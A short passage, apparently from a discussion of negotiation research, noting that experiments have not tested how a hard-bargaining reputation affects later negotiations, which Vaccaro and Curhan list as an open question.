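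None of these experiments let an agent build a reputation for hard bargaining and then bring it to negotiations with new counterparts. Vaccaro and Curhan list this among the questions still to test, since dominance might bring early gains that shrink as counterparts grow resentful or leave. They cite research finding that people who felt better about one negotiation did better financially in the next, though pride in a success could also make them do worse.
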